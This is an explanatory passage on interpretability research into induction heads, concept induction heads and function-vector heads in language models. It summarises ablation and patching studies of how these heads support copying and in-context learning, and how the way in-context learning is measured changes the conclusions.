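Random tokens are a good test of exact copying, but they can miss heads that copy only meaningful text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found such heads in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They named these concept induction heads, to distinguish them from the token induction heads identified in earlier work.

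The difference appears in words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to repeat this word, a token induction head promotes "w". A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely, even though that token comes one step later. Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to measure this effect:

concept copying score = average increase in the probability of the word's second token after patching the head

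To calculate the score, the researchers ran the model on two prompts, one that contained the word earlier and one where random tokens replaced it. They copied one head's output from the first run into the second, just before the word was due to begin, and measured the probability of "ax" one step later. They scored token induction heads by their effect on the very next token in a random sequence.

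The two scores identified mostly different heads. Heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, where models often store information about the word's meaning. For "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", they attended to "ane", while token induction heads attended to "window". Some heads also raised the probability of later tokens in random sequences, but their largest effects were at most a third as large as those on real words and names.

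Feucht and colleagues tested what each group of heads does by replacing the heads' outputs with averages and prompting the models to continue lists of ten words. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Without leading token heads | Without leading concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | fails | works |
| Copy English words | works | works |
| Translate words into English | works | much worse |
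| Give synonyms or antonyms | works | much worse |

A model can therefore copy an English word correctly by either route, so its answer alone doesn't show which one it used. After the researchers damaged exact copying by removing 32 token induction heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, changing the wording and order. Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a short computer program, replacing a loop with a more compact expression that gave the same result.

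Another experiment suggests that concept heads carry a word's meaning rather than its spelling. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to give the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted output changed which word the model translated but not the language of its answer.

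These findings suggest that Olsson and colleagues' definition could miss heads that are important for repeating ordinary text, because a head that copies only whole words could score poorly on random tokens. The division between token heads and concept heads isn't absolute, however. Some heads attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, some leading concept heads had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token heads.

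## From repeated sequences to in-context learning

Continuing an exactly repeated sequence is only one way a language model can use earlier text. The general ability, called in-context learning, is to improve predictions using information in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it, might supply most of this ability in transformers of every size. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

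### Two measures of in-context learning

Most researchers who study in-context learning use the term to mean few-shot learning. They give the model a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", and count how often it gives the right answer.

Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text when it has more of the preceding text. The loss at a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the penalty used in training, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

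in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

A model with a loss of 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th has a score of −0.4. Olsson and colleagues report this as 0.4 nats of in-context learning. Later studies reverse the subtraction so that a higher score is better. An improvement of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5 (e^0.4), for example from 10% to 15%.

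This score doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. But a repeated name, a familiar topic and a consistent style can all lower the loss at the 500th token, so the score doesn't show which of them the model is using.

### The abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Early in training, the models showed less than 0.15 nats of in-context learning. This rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, then hardly changed. (The paper's technical details give an earlier range for the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens.) The one-layer models never showed this increase.

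All of this is visible in the models' outputs. The researchers also scored the attention heads and found that induction heads formed during the same period. None formed in the one-layer models, which can't support them.

To see how the predictions had changed, the researchers compared a model's losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. Most of the changes were at repeated tokens. The ending "leys" in "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, because the same sequence had appeared earlier. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley" and the model now wrongly predicted "D", the first token of that name.

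The error is more informative than the success, because many kinds of improvement could make "Dursleys" easier to predict. If the model had become better at using the subject of the text, we might expect "Potter" to become easier too, since the previous sentence mentions the Potters. Induction would instead make "Potter" harder to predict. These two words are only an illustration, but the same method could be applied to any text without looking inside the model.

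Olsson and colleagues warn that the jump and the induction heads may share a cause. At this point in training, a model may be learning to combine attention heads in different layers, which would make induction possible but could also produce other mechanisms. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for such mechanisms. The timing is also less precise for large models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each, and the amount of training roughly doubled from one snapshot to the next.

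### Making induction easier to learn

Olsson and colleagues next changed the architecture so that induction would need only one layer. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the usual key at a position with the key from the position before:

new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

Here j is the position, and α is a number that each head learns during training. The function σ converts α to a weight between 0 and 1. In "lamp fish red lamp", a weight of 0.5 would make the key at "fish" an equal mix of the keys for "lamp" and "fish". A head at the second "lamp" could then attend to "fish" without a previous-token head.

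If induction causes the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it, and deeper models should show it earlier than usual. Both predictions held in the models tested, which had one or two layers.

This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed one of the two and the other changed with it. It also weakens the alternative explanation for small models. A one-layer model can't combine heads in different layers, so its jump doesn't require that general skill. But smeared keys could also help with any other computation that uses the previous token. And the experiment can't show how much in-context learning in a large model comes from other mechanisms, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge.

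### Removing induction heads from small models

The most direct test was to remove heads from the trained models. Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero while keeping every later head's attention pattern unchanged. This separates what the head contributes to later computations from its effect on where later heads attend. The test therefore captures little of a previous-token head's contribution to induction, since that head works mainly by directing the induction head's attention.

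In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence is strong because each head in such a model adds directly to the logits, apart from a rescaling. The other contribution to the logits depends only on the current token, so it can't carry information from earlier text.

The researchers also recorded how the loss on 10,000 separate tokens changed during the jump. Removing induction heads tended to reverse those changes. These results extend the *Harry Potter* comparison to a much larger sample and connect it to particular heads.

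Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from earlier text. If removing a head makes the model worse at using general knowledge, earlier text can help more, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens can widen even though the model is worse overall.

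Results for small models with MLPs were similar but harder to interpret, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads. One six-layer model had an induction head whose removal had the opposite effect. The researchers rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong" for attention-only models and "medium" for small models with MLPs.

They did no ablations on the largest models because of the compute required. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer to run, so doubling a model's size multiplies the total compute by about 2.5. For the largest models, the main claim therefore rested on correlation and analogy. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise limit the causal claim to attention-only models and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

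### Induction heads that match categories

Copying exact sequences seems too narrow to explain most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues therefore searched the 13-billion-parameter model for induction heads that also did something more abstract. They presented three such heads, all of which met the definition of an induction head on random tokens.

One copied repeated text literally. Another helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in an earlier sentence that should come next in meaning. The third matched categories in lines such as these, where the label depends on the kinds of words that come before it:

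| Line | Label |
|---|---|
| a month and an animal, such as "April frog" | 0 |
| a month and a fruit, such as "June grape" | 1 |
| a colour and an animal, such as "purple snake" | 2 |
| a colour and a fruit, such as "blue pear" | 3 |

At the colon before a new label, the third head gave about 65% of its attention to the right positions in earlier lines. Spreading its attention evenly over the earlier labels would give about 25%. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and largely ignored "grey bird", although that line also contains "bird".

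The researchers suggest that a head could do this by applying the induction rule to more abstract information. If earlier layers give months similar representations, a query from one month can match a key from another. Olsson and colleagues describe translation in the same way, with the head finding an earlier word similar to the current one and promoting a word similar to the one that followed it. Literal copying would be the special case where the two passages are identical.

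These examples show that a head that copies random tokens can also do more abstract work. They don't show how common such heads are, and the researchers didn't remove the heads to see whether the model still labelled or translated correctly. Feucht and colleagues later ran ablations and found that translation depended mainly on concept induction heads rather than on heads that copy random tokens.

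### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later did the ablations missing from the original study. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, they tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on few-shot tasks. They took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers.

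In one task, the label "Foo" marked a repeated pair of letters, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" marked random letters. In another, "Foo" marked a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marked a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task and model | Full model | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
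|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pattern, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letter pattern, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word categories, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word categories, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing even 1% of the heads, about ten of Llama's 1,024, lowered its accuracy on the letter task from 91.3% to 59.7%. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improved with ten examples compared with none. When Llama had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

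They also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the letter and word tasks, this usually hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it often hurt more. The heads therefore seem to matter because of their induction-like pattern of attention. However, the blocked tokens included the labels, and a head that worked out the task in some other way might also need to attend to those.

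Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5 models long sequences of random tokens in repeated blocks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The simplest induction rule isn't enough because "c" is followed by "a" in one block and by "b" in another. The model has to use the surrounding tokens to decide which earlier "c" is relevant.

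When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect, so the damage didn't come simply from losing that many heads.

The researchers also found that only induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right earlier block. After they removed one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose the right block. An induction head can therefore do more than follow the simplest rule if it receives suitable information.

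The result is strong evidence that these models need induction heads for this task. It is weaker evidence about in-context learning in general, because the sequences consist entirely of repetition and the right answer has always appeared earlier in the sequence.

Evidence from smaller models is mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and two small Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer had a similar or larger effect. GPT-2 small has several induction heads, so the others may have kept copying when one was removed.

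### Function-vector heads

Induction heads have a rival explanation for few-shot learning. Some attention heads produce an output that represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite", and researchers call this output a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified these heads as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, and average a head's output.
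2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

They compared the top 2% of heads on this score with the top 2% of induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models the two groups didn't overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the model's heads, and a typical induction head ranked equally high on function-vector score.

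This correlation can confound ablations. Yin and Steinhardt also found at first that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test but kept all the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either group had a similar effect.

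Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate the groups this way, so some of the damage they found may come from heads that do both jobs. Another difference is that their prompts always contained the possible answers, such as "Foo" and "Bar", whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks required a word that wasn't in the prompt. Induction heads could matter for the first kind of task but contribute little to the second. Nobody has yet shown how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

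Function-vector heads also differ from one another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads that were selected for their sensitivity to the examples work against the correct answer, much as the negative name mover heads do in IOI.

### How the measure changes the verdict

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of few-shot accuracy, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, including GPT-2 small, neither kind of head mattered clearly more than random heads. Olsson and colleagues' strongest result for small models therefore can't be assumed to hold for other small models.

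*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal at about three billion parameters. It compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that used some of its layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, while the loss difference depended more on induction heads. The other two models relied on induction heads more than the standard one did, so the balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model is built.

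Measurements at each token position help explain the reversal. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then largely levelled off. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing as the text became longer, presumably because there was more earlier text to copy from.

Suppose that removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.5 nats at both the 50th and 500th tokens. The in-context learning score is the difference between those two losses, so it doesn't change. Suppose also that removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.4 at the 500th, so the score worsens by 0.3. By this measure only the induction heads matter, although removing the function-vector heads raises the loss more at both positions. These figures are invented, but in Kapl and colleagues' standard model function-vector heads did remain more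 important for predicting late tokens.

The subtraction also hides differences between models. Olsson and colleagues found about 0.4 nats of in-context learning in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so the advantage largely cancels when the score compares the 50th and 500th tokens. A constant score therefore doesn't show that large and small models use earlier text equally well or in the same way.

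### Training models without rewarding copying

Induction heads could still be important for few-shot learning as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction head had started as a function-vector head. They speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

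Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained one one-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with a method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss wherever a pair of neighbouring tokens repeats an earlier pair. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss, so the model gained nothing from predicting them by induction. They then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals or translating words.

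| Test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot tasks, right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens still repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, so the reduced training signal didn't cause the drop in copying. The last two rows suggest that the ordinary model gets some few-shot answers by copying them from the examples. The HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model when the answers couldn't be copied.

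The ordinary model showed the familiar jump in the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, whereas the HAPAX model got worse on this measure. When the researchers limited the comparison to texts in which induction could predict neither token, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues discovered therefore seems to reflect mostly the model learning to copy, as the mechanism predicts. It is a poor indicator of when a model learns tasks whose answers it can't copy.

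HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, but only one head in the HAPAX model did, and it developed gradually. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for the few-shot tasks. A model can therefore learn such tasks without many strong induction heads suddenly appearing, but a few weak ones may still help. Accuracy was low on many of the tasks, however, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind. Two further pairs of runs and a pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends.
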